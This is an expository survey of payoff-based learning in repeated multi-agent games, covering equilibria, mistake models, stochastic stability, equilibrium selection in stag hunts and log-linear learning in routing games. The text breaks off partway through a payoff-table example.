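# Learning from one's own payoffs in games with many agents: convergence, mistakes and stable outcomes

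## Games, payoff-based learning and rare mistakes: the background

In payoff-based learning, an agent (a person, a firm, a program) chooses an action, sees what the action earned, and uses only its own results to choose again, without seeing what anyone else did or earned. The usual example is a commuter who picks a route to work each morning and learns how long the drive took. Her time depends on how many other people took the same roads, but she does not know who they are or which routes they picked. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, describes such people as playing a game without knowing what the game is or who else is in it.

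The commuter's problem would be easy on empty roads. She could time every route for a few weeks and keep the one with the lowest average time. But other drivers are timing routes too, so her averages go out of date. As Young writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned." A side street that took twenty minutes in March was quick because few people had tried it. By May it takes thirty, because enough other drivers have found it quick and started using it. Young calls this a passive error: the commuter's unchanged choice has become the wrong one because other people changed theirs.

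A learner also influences what the other agents learn. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give a small game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down always gives the first player a higher payoff than Up (2 instead of 1 against Left, 4 instead of 3 against Right). But the other player's best response to Down is Left, so a first player who always chooses Down ends up with 2 each round. If she keeps playing Up instead, the other player learns to play Right, and she gets 3. They conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when the other players are learning too. A commuter who does not know that anyone is responding to her can hardly teach on purpose, but her choices still affect what the other drivers experience.

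Economists, engineers and computer scientists have asked which learning rules bring a group of agents to a stable outcome when each agent learns from its own payoffs, and how long this takes when the group is large. Their answers use a common set of definitions.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, each with a set of actions and a payoff function. An action profile specifies one action for each agent, and agent i's payoff function, U_i, gives her payoff for every profile. Welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. The agents here play the same game every period.

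A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma appears several times below. Two agents each choose A or B, and each cell lists the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **First agent plays B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both agents to play B. An agent that switches to A while the other stays at B drops from 0.2 to 0. When both play A, either agent can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by switching alone, so that profile is not an equilibrium. Yet it has the highest welfare in the table, 1.0, compared with 0.8 when the agents choose differently and 0.4 at the equilibrium. A rule that reliably finds the equilibrium of this game therefore finds the profile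 with the lowest welfare, so it matters a good deal whether a designer wants an equilibrium or the highest welfare.

An equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises and mixed if someone does. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each gets 1 if she has a road to herself and 0 if they share. The game has two pure equilibria, one for each way of splitting up. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver tosses a fair coin, so they share a road half the time. Neither driver can gain by changing her strategy, because both roads are equally good when the other driver is tossing a coin. Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, but some have only mixed ones.

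With more drivers, the number of equilibria can be very large. The working paper *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* reports a laboratory game in which 18 people choose between a main road and a side road. In equilibrium, 12 take the main road and 6 take the side road. Since the drivers are interchangeable, any 6 of them can take the side road, so 18,564 different action profiles are equilibria.

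Two classes of game matter especially for learning. In a potential game, every agent's gain from changing its own action equals the change in one common function of the profile, called the potential. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is a potential game, with a potential of 0 when both agents play A, 0.3 when only one plays B, and 0.5 when both play B. An agent who switches from A to B gains 0.3 if the other plays A and 0.2 if the other plays B, which matches the increase in the potential. Whenever one agent changes its action to improve its own payoff, the potential rises. With finitely many profiles it cannot rise forever, so agents who take turns improving must stop at a pure equilibrium. The potential need not track welfare. In this game it is highest when both agents play B, which is the profile with the lowest welfare.

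The other class has to do with whether agents can feel one another's presence. A game is interdependent if every proper subgroup of agents can change the payoff of someone outside it, whatever is being played. In symbols, for every profile a and every proper subgroup J there must be an agent i outside J and a joint choice a′_J for the subgroup such that

U_i(a′_J, a_−J) ≠ U_i(a_J, a_−J),

where a_−J stands for the actions of everyone outside J. Two towns with no road in common fail the test. So does a game from Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, where one agent earns 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B no matter what the other agent does. Welfare is highest when both choose B, but the second agent has no means of making the first one notice. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random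 Games*, give this as the reason for assuming interdependence: an agent whom nobody else can affect may sit forever on an action that suits it and harms the rest. The condition is weaker than it looks. Young points out that it holds in any game without payoff ties, and so in almost any game whose payoffs come from a random draw.

### What an agent can see

At one extreme, an agent sees everything, including the other agents' payoff functions. Such agents could each work out the equilibria before the first round, so they would not need to learn the game by playing it. They would still have to agree on one equilibrium, which is hard with 18,564 candidates.

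Take away knowledge of other agents' payoffs and what remains is an uncoupled rule. The agent knows its own payoff function and may watch what everybody does. Marden and colleagues write such a rule as

p_i(t) = F_i(a(0), …, a(t−1); U_i),

where p_i(t) lists the probabilities with which agent i picks each of its actions in period t, and a(0), …, a(t−1) are the full action profiles of all earlier periods. A driver with an uncoupled rule would have a traffic report for every road and a formula that turns it into travel times. She could say afterwards what any other route would have cost her. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that even this much information does not allow a deterministic rule that is sure to reach equilibrium in every game.

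A payoff-based rule uses less still, only the agent's own past actions and payoffs:

p_i(t) = F_i(a_i(0), U_i(a(0)), …, a_i(t−1), U_i(a(t−1))).

A payoff-based rule uses the payoff function only through the payoffs the agent has received. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) compares the game to a black box and notes that the agent need not know how many other agents there are, or even its own payoff function. The literature also calls these rules "completely uncoupled" or, following *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006), "radically uncoupled". Every payoff-based rule is uncoupled, but not every uncoupled rule is payoff-based.

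The difference between the two can easily be created in a laboratory. In the 18-driver experiment, people in one group of sessions were told only their own travel time, while people in another were told the times on both roads. Those in the first group could learn what the other road was like only by driving on it. Every payoff-based learner likewise has to try an alternative to learn about it, which lowers its payoff whenever the alternative is worse.

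### What it means to converge

Researchers use "converges" in at least four different senses when describing a learning rule, and some results seem to contradict each other only because they concern different kinds of convergence.

Play may settle for good, meaning that from some period on the action profile is an equilibrium and never changes. Hart and Mas-Colell (2005) found an uncoupled rule that achieves this in any game with a pure equilibrium, using only the last two periods of play. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those periods and its own action is a best reply to the others'. Otherwise it picks an action at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents keep picking at random until both play B twice in a row, after which neither changes action. The rule is not payoff-based, because an agent has to see the others' actions to know whether they repeated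 them.

A more modest aim is for play to be at equilibrium most of the time. Let p_t be the proportion of the first t periods in which the agents played an equilibrium. Young defines play as being at equilibrium "at least r of the time" if, with probability one, the lower limit of p_t as t grows is at least r. Departures may continue forever under this definition, and they can come in long runs, as long as they are rare on average. This is usually the natural standard for agents who keep experimenting, because they never settle permanently on one action.

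Another notion is convergence of the average of play, where the share of past periods in which agents made each choice settles down. These shares can settle at equilibrium values even if agents do badly in every period. Suppose the two drivers with two identical roads both start on the left one and both switch every day. Each spends half her days on each road, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they are stuck on the same road every morning. A less contrived example is Regret Matching, an uncoupled rule by which an agent switches to other actions with probabilities proportional to how much better they would have done in the past. Its long-run frequencies converge to the set of correlated equilibria, a looser notion in which agents may act on a shared signal such as a traffic light. But when Talebi plotted its play averaged over a moving window of 200 periods, the short-run behaviour was still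 unstable.

Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies in use, not just their average over time, approach equilibrium. If the equilibrium is mixed, the actions keep varying while their probabilities settle down. Germano and Lugosi showed that payoff-based agents can achieve last-iterate convergence. Under their rule, which uses only an agent's own past payoffs, the agents' mixed strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one. The rule relies on random search, so the limit on deterministic rules does not apply to it.

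### Two models of mistakes

A mistake is a choice that differs from the one an agent would make under the same rule without noise. A deliberate departure to gain information is usually called an experiment. The mathematics is often the same for both, and it requires a formula for the probability of each departure.

The simplest formula makes all mistakes equally likely, no matter how much they reduce the agent's payoff. An agent with k actions picks the best one with probability 1 − ε and each of the others with probability ε/(k − 1), where ε is the mistake rate.

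Logit choice makes costly mistakes rarer. The agent picks action a with probability

exp(u(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/T),

where u(a) is the payoff to action a, the sum runs over all the agent's actions, and T is a positive number called the temperature. At a very high temperature the agent picks almost at random, and as T falls towards zero it picks the best action almost always. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, playing A by mistake costs 0.3 if the other agent plays A and 0.2 if the other plays B. At T = 0.1 the two mistakes have probabilities of 4.7% and 11.9%. At T = 0.05 these fall to 0.25% and 1.8%, so the cheaper mistake has gone from two and a half times as likely to about seven times. Cooling does more than make mistakes rare; it also spreads their probabilities further and further apart.

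Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, writes the probability of a mistake in both the uniform and logit models as a power of ε. With two actions, the logit probability of a mistake that lowers the payoff by d is close to exp(−d/T) when T is small, which is ε^d if ε = exp(−1/T). In the uniform model, a mistake has probability ε^1 regardless of the payoff lost. Sandholm collects examples in which this difference in exponents alone changes which outcome prevails in the long run.

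Neither formula is payoff-based as it stands, because both require the agent to know what each action would earn right now, and the commuter does not know this. A payoff-based version must either replace u(a), for example with a payoff the agent remembers from an earlier trial, or apply the noise to a habit, so that the agent keeps to its usual action with probability 1 − ε and tries another with probability ε.

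### Stochastic stability

Rare mistakes can decide where a group of agents ends up. Take a process with two states, X and Y, say two traffic patterns in the same town, both of which would last forever if nobody erred. In any period the process leaves X with probability ε², because two drivers must err at once, and leaves Y with probability ε, because one is enough. Let s be the share of time the process spends in X. Over a long stretch it must leave X about as often as it returns, so

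s × ε² = (1 − s) × ε, which gives s = 1/(1 + ε).

At ε = 0.01 the process spends about 99% of its time in X, and at ε = 0.001 about 99.9%. Without mistakes, it would have stayed wherever it started. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the process spends there does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate goes to zero, so X is stochastically stable and Y is not.

Larger problems can be analysed with a general method that Young developed in the early 1990s from earlier work by the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell. It begins by describing the agents' behaviour as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The state must therefore include everything the agents' rules use, which may be much more than the last action profile.

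The next step is to set the mistake rate to zero and find where the process can settle. It can settle in a single state or in a group of states that it keeps moving among and never leaves. Marden and colleagues, who set out the method in full, call both recurrence classes.

When mistakes are possible again, resistance measures how hard it is to get from one resting place to another. A transition has resistance r if its probability divided by ε^r tends to a positive, finite number as ε shrinks to 0. A transition that needs no mistake has resistance 0. Constant factors don't affect resistance. If the process left X with probability 3ε² instead of ε², the resistance would still be 2. At ε = 0.01 the process would spend 97% of its time in X instead of 99%, but the limit would be the same. Along a path of several transitions the probabilities multiply, so the resistances add up. Between any two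 resting places, only the path with the least resistance matters.

The last step uses rooted trees. A tree rooted at one resting place has a single arrow out of each of the others, and following the arrows always leads to the root. For each root, we find the tree whose arrows have the smallest total resistance. The stochastically stable states are those in the resting places where this minimum is lowest. In the two-state example, the only tree rooted at X is the arrow from Y, with resistance 1, and the only tree rooted at Y is the arrow from X, with resistance 2, so only X is stochastically stable.

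Trees matter here because of an exact formula. In a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other, the long-run share of time the chain spends in a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at that state, where each tree contributes the product of the probabilities on its arrows. If those probabilities are powers of ε, their product is ε raised to the sum of the exponents. When ε is tiny, the tree with the smallest sum of exponents therefore contributes far more than the others.

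With two states, the trees are unnecessary, because the process spends most of its time in the state that is harder to leave. With three, the state that is hardest to leave can be one the process rarely visits. Suppose moving between Y and Z has resistance 1 in either direction, moving from either of them to X has resistance 4, and leaving X has resistance 2 towards Y and 3 towards Z. X is then the hardest state to leave. But the best tree rooted at X has total resistance 5 (1 for the arrow between Y and Z, and 4 for the arrow into X), while the best trees rooted at Y and at Z each total 3. The process therefore mostly moves between Y and Z, and the share of time it spends in X is of order ε².

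The method is almost trivial to apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least when agents pick the best reply to the other's last action and make uniform mistakes. Playing B is always the best reply, so the process without mistakes has only one resting place, which is therefore stochastically stable. At ε = 0.01, both agents play B in 98% of periods and both play A in one period out of 10,000. Mistakes alone do not lead these agents to the outcome that is better for both, which requires a different rule.

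Stochastic stability describes the very long run, and waiting times grow quickly with resistance. A smaller mistake rate makes the prediction sharper but also lengthens the wait. In the two-state example with ε = 0.01, the process takes 100 periods on average to leave Y and 10,000 to leave X. If a period is a day, as it is for the commuter, 10,000 periods is about 27 years, and an exit with resistance 5 would take about 27 million years.

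## Two conventions in one population: how the kind of mistake decides which survives

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, so rare mistakes could not affect which equilibrium was selected. They matter more in a population that could settle on either of two conventions, such as two incompatible messaging apps. Two models from 1993 showed how to work out which convention lasts. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread while mutations, the paper's term for mistakes, keep disturbing it. In Young's model, players choose the best reply to a sample of past play and occasionally make mistakes.

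The players in these models know the payoff table and see at least some of what others choose, so their rules are uncoupled but not payoff-based. The models are still useful for understanding payoff-based learning because one can change only how players make mistakes and see whether a different convention survives.

### Twenty players and two conventions

Suppose 20 people play a game in which each chooses one action to use against all 19 others. Action A gives a payoff of 4 against someone who also plays A and 0 against someone who plays B. Action B gives a payoff of 3 against anyone. This game is called a stag hunt because A is like hunting a stag, which takes cooperation, and B is like catching a hare alone.

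In each period, one randomly chosen player looks at what the others are doing and picks the action with the higher average payoff. A has the higher payoff if more than three quarters of the others play it, which means at least 15 of the 19. Without mistakes, all-A and all-B would both last forever.

Now the revising player picks the wrong action with probability ε. If four players switch from all-A to B by mistake, each of the 16 remaining A players still sees 15 others playing A, so she stays with A, and the four return to A when they next revise. After a fifth mistake, each A player sees only 14 others playing A, so B is her best reply. If A players are the next to revise, the whole population can move to B without another mistake. Starting from all-B, it takes 15 mistakes to reach the same state of 15 A players and 5 B players. Leaving all-A therefore has resistance 5 and leaving all-B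 has resistance 15, so only all-B is stochastically stable.

In this process, the population is at all-B exactly ((1 − ε)/ε)^10 times as often as at all-A. If one choice in ten is a mistake, that ratio is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

Yet everyone earns more at all-A, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives 4 per encounter instead of 3. All-B is risk-dominant, meaning that B is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either action. Against such a partner, A earns 2 on average and B earns 3. Because B is still the best reply when half the others play A, more than half the population must switch to upset all-B, but less than half to upset all-A. The same reasoning applies to any symmetric game with two actions and two such conventions, so in a large population uniform mistakes favour the risk-dominant convention even if its payoff is lower.

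Young's model gives the same numbers through a different process. Two new players meet in each period, and each looks at a random sample of what earlier players in the other role did. Suppose the convention is A and each sample contains 20 past choices. If five players in a row in one role choose B by mistake, someone in the other role may draw a sample that includes all five. Against that sample, B gives the same payoff as A, so she may choose B too. If the record of past play is long enough compared with the samples, the population can then switch to B without further mistakes. Switching from B to A takes 15 such mistakes in a row.

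### When players err less in the better convention

Both models assume that players err equally often whatever the population is playing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, found this hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that mistakes are experiments. When everyone plays A, each player already earns the highest payoff in the game and has little reason to try anything else. When everyone plays B, players might well experiment in the hope of reaching the better convention.

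Suppose players err at rate ε⁴ when at least 16 of them play A, and at rate ε otherwise. Leaving all-A still takes five mistakes, but each now adds 4 to the resistance, for a total of 20. Leaving all-B still has resistance 15, so all-A becomes the stochastically stable convention. At ε = 0.1, players near all-A err once in 10,000 choices, and the population is at all-A more than 400,000 times as often as at all-B.

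Any exponent above 3 has the same effect. In Bergin and Lipman's own example, the two conventions have payoffs of 8 and 6, and upsetting them takes about 40% and 60% of a large population, so an exponent above 3/2 is enough to reverse the prediction. At the borderline exponent, both conventions survive, and multiplying one of the mistake rates by a suitable constant can produce any division of time between them. At any other exponent, such constants do not change which convention survives, because they do not affect resistance.

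Their theorem extends beyond these examples to any process with finitely many states and any model of mistakes that lets the process get from every state to every other. For any long-run distribution that the process could have without mistakes, there are arbitrarily small mistake rates that bring the long-run distribution with mistakes arbitrarily close to it. In particular, any strict convention, meaning one where each player would lose by deviating alone, can be the one that survives. The proof uses a fixed-point argument, which shows that such rates exist but not that anyone would make mistakes at those rates.

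Bergin and Lipman took their result mainly as a reason to study mistakes more carefully, since a prediction based on rare mistakes is only as good as the theory or evidence behind the mistake rates. One could also conclude from it that rare mistakes predict nothing.

Logit choice, the noise used in log-linear learning, is one such theory, but all-A does not survive under it either. A player who strays from all-A gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, while one who strays from all-B gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The resistance to leaving a convention is the sum of these losses along the path that makes the sum smallest. It is about 2.9 for all-A and 22.9 for all-B, so logit mistakes favour B more strongly than uniform ones do. All-A survives only if players err much less when they are doing well. Logit players err less when a mistake would greatly reduce their payoff, which in this game makes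 all-B harder to leave.

### Mistakes in the laboratory

Experimenters can test these assumptions by comparing people's choices with the best reply. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, did this for coordination games on networks. In 96% of decisions, people chose the myopic best reply, the action with the highest payoff if the others didn't change theirs. They deviated less often when deviating would have reduced their payoff more, which is evidence against uniform mistakes and for something like logit.

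Mäs and Nax found that the frequency of deviations also varied with the payoffs people had received, in patterns related to trial and error, so the deviations were not pure noise. They found little evidence that deviations clustered in time or space, which supports the usual assumption that people err independently. They did find evidence of differences between individuals, which the models with a single mistake rate leave out.

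Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, tested a large population of two groups that preferred different equilibria. Their subjects' behaviour was again highly consistent with myopic best replies, but how often subjects deviated depended on the best reply's payoff and not on the deviation's payoff. This fits poorly with logit choice, in which only the difference between the two payoffs matters. It is closer to the dependence Bergin and Lipman had in mind, where people's willingness to experiment depends on how well they are doing.

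If people make fewer mistakes when their best reply has a higher payoff, all-A gains some protection, because the best reply's payoff is 4 there and 3 at all-B. The amount of protection depends on how strongly payoffs affect mistakes. Suppose each mistake has a resistance equal to the payoff of the best reply. In the 20-player game, leaving all-A would then have a total resistance of about 18, against 45 for leaving all-B. The effect would have to be far stronger for all-A to survive, because leaving all-A takes only five mistakes and leaving all-B takes 15.

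Lim and Neary also found that each group had its own pattern of deviations and that deviations tapered off over time, whereas stochastic stability assumes a constant mistake rate, however small. Bergin and Lipman mention a model by Lawrence Blume in which players experiment less in a state the more often the population has been there. A convention that happens to prevail early may then become too stable for later mistakes to upset, so more than one long-run outcome is again possible.

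Another network experiment casts doubt on the prediction itself. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though the other one was risk-dominant. Inexperienced groups coordinated by adapting to one another, and the shape of the network did not affect their chance of reaching the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The way subjects reacted to deviations from an established equilibrium also challenged the idea that noise favours risk dominance. If people keep playing A after a few others switch to B, because they expect those others to switch back, then a count of mistakes that assumes best replies will underestimate how stable all-A is.

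### Players who like or dislike risk

A player's best reply also depends on how she feels about uncertainty. A is a gamble that pays 4 or 0 depending on whom she meets, while B is a sure 3. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let players value a random payoff R at

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E denotes the expected value and β measures the attitude to risk. At β = 0 the formula reduces to the expected payoff. A positive β gives extra weight to good results, so the player seeks risk, and a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones.

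For the game above, their formula implies that a player prefers A once the share of A players exceeds (exp(3β) − 1)/(exp(4β) − 1). The table shows the effect of this threshold on a population of 20 with uniform mistakes. As in their model, a player counts herself among her possible opponents.

| β | Share of A players above which A is better | Mistakes to leave all-A | Mistakes to leave all-B |
|---|---|---|---|
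| −1 | 97% | 1 | 20 |
| 0 | 75% | 5 | 15 |
| 0.61 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 36% | 13 | 8 |

All-B is stochastically stable when β is below about 0.61, and all-A is stochastically stable when β is above it. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that a single such threshold exists whenever the payoff-dominant convention differs from the one that is safest in the worst case. Logit mistakes also produce a threshold, but for this game it is about 0.90, so players must like risk even more for all-A to be stable. A convention that both pays more and is safer in the worst case survives under either kind of mistake, whatever the players' attitude to risk, as long as the population is large enough.

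The threshold of 0.61 requires a strong taste for risk. A player with that β is indifferent between a sure 3 and a fair coin toss for 4 or nothing, although the toss is worth only 2 on average. People who are merely less cautious than average would still end up at all-B.

Mixed populations can have a lower average payoff than either convention. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, change the game slightly so that B yields 3 against A but only 2 against B. In their example, 30% of the agents are risk-seeking, with β = 2, and play A as soon as just over 2% of the population does. The other 70% are risk-averse, with β = −0.5, and play A only if about 88% do. When the first group plays A and the second plays B, 30% of the population is playing A, so every agent is choosing her own best reply. The average payoff in this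 polarised state is 1.97, compared with 2 at all-B and 4 at all-A.

The tree method from the previous section shows how stable the polarised state is. Take 100 agents with uniform mistakes. Starting from all-B, three mistakes are enough for the risk-seeking agents to move to A. Starting from all-A, 13 mistakes are enough for the risk-averse agents to move to B. Moving from the polarised state to all-B takes 28 mistakes, and moving from it to all-A takes 58. The minimum total resistance of a tree rooted at the polarised state is therefore 16, compared with 41 for all-B and 61 for all-A. The population will spend nearly all its time divided, even though every agent, by her own valuation of risk, would be better off at all-A.

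A planner who can make agents more risk-seeking, such as a robot designer, can bring about all-A instead. Mohammadi and colleagues show that this works if the planner changes enough agents by a large enough amount, and that exceeding one of these thresholds doesn't make up for missing the other.

### A rule that needs only payoffs

Every player so far could see what others were doing. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, studies perturbed learning automata, in which each agent learns only from its own payoffs, for games where all payoffs are positive. The agent keeps a probability for each of its actions. In each period it draws an action from these probabilities, except that with a small probability λ it picks one completely at random. If the action gives a payoff of u, the agent moves its probabilities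 a fraction γu of the way towards always choosing that action, where γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.01, playing an action that gives a payoff of 5 would raise its probability from 50% to 52.5%.

Since payoffs are positive, an agent becomes more likely to repeat any action it uses, and this likelihood grows faster for actions with higher payoffs. An agent can therefore get stuck on a poor action by repeating it. Without the random picks, the agents end up repeating one action profile, and the picks occasionally move them away from it. Chasparis had earlier used stochastic stability to prove convergence guarantees for this rule in coordination games with any number of agents and actions.

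The newer version adds an aspiration level, a benchmark that slowly follows the payoffs the agent receives. An action whose payoff is at least the aspiration level gets the usual reinforcement. If the payoff is lower, the reinforcement is smaller, but never below a small positive number h. Chasparis proved that, with this addition, the stochastically stable outcomes are pure Nash equilibria in every weakly acyclic game with positive payoffs, provided that the step size and any noise in the payoffs are small enough. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any action profile, some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time leads to a pure equilibrium. All potential games are weakly acyclic.

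Aspirations can also change which equilibrium survives. Suppose just two agents play the original stag hunt, with 1 added to every payoff to keep payoffs positive. Both earn 5 at A and 4 at B, and an agent playing A alone earns 1. Chasparis shows that an agent that tries a new action paying u adopts it with probability of about exp(−c/(γu)), where c is a constant. For comparing routes, the resistance of each change is therefore 1/u.

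Without aspirations, the route from A to B has resistance 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, because each agent earns 4 when it adopts B. On the route from B to A, the first agent earns only 1 when it adopts A and the second earns 5, so the resistance is 1/1 + 1/5 = 1.2. B is therefore harder to leave than A, so the agents spend most of their time there, as in the 1993 models.

With aspirations, whichever agent leaves an equilibrium first earns less than it is used to. If the penalty for disappointment is strong enough, that agent's reinforcement falls to h, and the first change has resistance 1/h whether the agents are leaving A or B. The second change has resistance 1/4 towards B and 1/5 towards A, so the agents now spend most of their time at A, the payoff-dominant equilibrium. This holds in the limit where the random picks become rare first and the step size shrinks afterwards, so it gives little indication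 of how long agents with an ordinary step size would take to reach A.

### How long the wait is

When everyone meets everyone, a quarter of the population must make mistakes to upset all-A, so as the population grows, the number of mistakes needed grows in proportion and the waiting time grows exponentially.

Suppose the mistake rate is 4%, the share of deviations in the experiment by Mäs and Nax, and each player revises about once a day. With uniform mistakes, 20 players in the original stag hunt would leave all-A after about a year on average. For 40 players, the average wait is about 165 years, which is longer than a human lifetime, so it hardly matters in practice that all-B is stochastically stable.

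Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that the wait can be far shorter when players meet only their neighbours. Suppose the same players are arranged in a circle and each plays only with the two people next to her. The average payoff from A is then 4 if both neighbours play A, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so a player with even one neighbour on B prefers B. If everyone is playing A and one player switches to B by mistake, a neighbour revises before she does about two times in three, and that neighbour also switches to B. Each of the two now has a neighbour on B and prefers to keep playing it, so B spreads around the circle in both directions without further mistakes. One mistake can therefore be enough, however many players there are. At the same 4% mistake rate, B would take over in less than three weeks with either 20 or 40 players.

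Limited information can have a similar effect even when anyone can meet anyone. Gabriel Kreindler and H. Peyton Young studied waiting times for players who see a random sample of others' actions and then make a logit choice. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) analyses the same choice rule in a very large population. If one action is the best reply whenever at least one of the k people in a sample plays it, the population has only one equilibrium at any noise level, and that equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise disappears.

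In the stag hunt, samples of three meet this condition. If one of the three people sampled plays B, A's average payoff is 8/3, which is less than B's payoff of 3, so the player chooses B. When almost everyone plays A, a sample of three is about three times as likely as a single draw to include a B player. The number of B players therefore roughly triples each time everyone has revised about once, until most of the population plays B. A few early mistakes can start this in a population of any size, and doubling the number of players adds at most about a day to the wait.

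## Drivers choosing roads: learning by noisy choice in potential games

When mistakes are very rare, we can find the convention that survives by counting them. For agents who make logit mistakes in a potential game, an exact formula also gives the share of time they spend at each action profile, at any temperature. These agents follow a rule that Lawrence Blume proposed in 1993, now known as log-linear learning or logit dynamics.

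Suppose three drivers each choose between a left road and a right road every day. A driver's payoff is minus the number of drivers on her road, including herself. Under log-linear learning, one randomly chosen driver may change roads each day while the other two stay where they are. She works out her payoff on each road, given where the others are, and picks one by logit choice.

If all three drivers are on the left road, whoever revises compares a cost of 3 for staying with a cost of 1 for moving. At a temperature of 1, she moves with probability 88%, which creates a two-to-one split. If one of the pair revises next, either road would cost her 2, so she is equally likely to pick either, and the split remains two-to-one. If the lone driver revises instead, she joins the other two by mistake with probability 12%.

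The probability of going from a split to all three drivers on one road is therefore 4%, a third of 12%. If s is the share of time they spend all on one road, they leave that state as often as they return to it when s × 0.88 = (1 − s) × 0.04, so s is about 4%.

### The long-run distribution

The general formula gives the same answer without tracking individual drivers' moves. *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection* (Shamma, 2010) gives the potential for routing games like this one. For each road, the formula adds the cost to a driver when one driver uses it, when two do, and so on up to the actual number, then adds these totals across roads. A two-to-one split has a potential cost of (1 + 2) + 1 = 4, and three drivers on one road have 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The potential Φ is minus this cost.

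In the long run, the share of time the agents spend at profile a is

μ(a) = exp(Φ(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Φ(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all profiles. Here six profiles are two-to-one splits and two have everyone on one road. At T = 1 the bad profiles therefore take up 2e^(−6) / (6e^(−4) + 2e^(−6)), or 4.3% of the time.

To see why the formula holds, take two profiles a and a′ that differ only in agent i's action. With N agents, the probability of moving from a to a′ in one round is

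(1/N) × exp(U_i(a′)/T) / S,

where S adds up exp(payoff/T) over all of agent i's actions while the others stay put. The probability of moving back has the same N and the same S, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exp((U_i(a′) − U_i(a))/T). In a potential game, the difference in payoff equals the difference in potential. If the shares of time are proportional to exp(Φ/T), moves from a to a′ are therefore exactly as frequent as moves back. This is true of every such pair, so the shares don't change. No other distribution has this property, because the agents can get from any profile to any other.

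*Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) points out that log-linear learning in a potential game is the same Markov chain as Glauber dynamics, which physicists already knew as a standard model of particles at a given temperature.

A profile whose potential is d below the maximum gets exp(−d/T) times as much time as a profile that maximises the potential. With d = 2, that is 14% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 0.5. As T goes to zero, only the profiles that maximise the potential keep a positive share of the time, so they are the stochastically stable ones.

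The argument requires the gain in payoff to equal the gain in potential, not just to have the same sign, because logit probabilities depend on the size of the gain. In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) showed that outside these exact potential games, the rule can fail to select the potential's maximum.

### When the potential and welfare disagree

With two identical roads, the same outcomes are best for both the potential and welfare, since the drivers' total cost is 5 when they split up and 9 when they don't. This changes if the right road is replaced by a long detour whose cost is 4 however many drivers take it. If all three use the left road, each has a cost of 3, and nobody wants to switch. The potential cost is 6 and the total cost is 9. If one driver took the detour, the potential cost would rise to 7 but the total would fall to 8. At T = 0.2, log-linear learning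 keeps all three on the left road 98% of the time.

By the formula, both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma play B 78% of the time at T = 0.1 and 96% of the time at T = 0.05, although this profile has the lowest welfare in the game.

A designer who controls the payoffs can remove the conflict by charging each agent for its effect on the total. A third driver on the left road raises the total cost there from 4 to 9, so she would pay 5 and prefer the detour. With two drivers there, each pays 3 and stays. Under these charges, the potential cost equals the total cost, so the rule favours the best outcome for the group. Engineers who program robots or sensors can choose payoffs this way, while a city would need tolls.

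### What the drivers would have to know

Log-linear learning is uncoupled but not payoff-based, because it uses logit choice directly. *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides that also uses three drivers and two roads, suggests that the driver who revises needs something like a traffic report for the other road. The drivers must also take turns, which requires a way to decide whose turn it is. Finally, the driver who revises must be free to choose any action, and a robot that can move only to a neighbouring position does not meet this condition.

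In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) relaxed all three requirements. They gave up the exact formula and asked only that the potential's maximisers remain the stochastically stable profiles.

Limited movement turns out to be less innocent than it looks. In an example from Shamma's slides, two agents receive the same payoff, and the second can move only between neighbouring columns:

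| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

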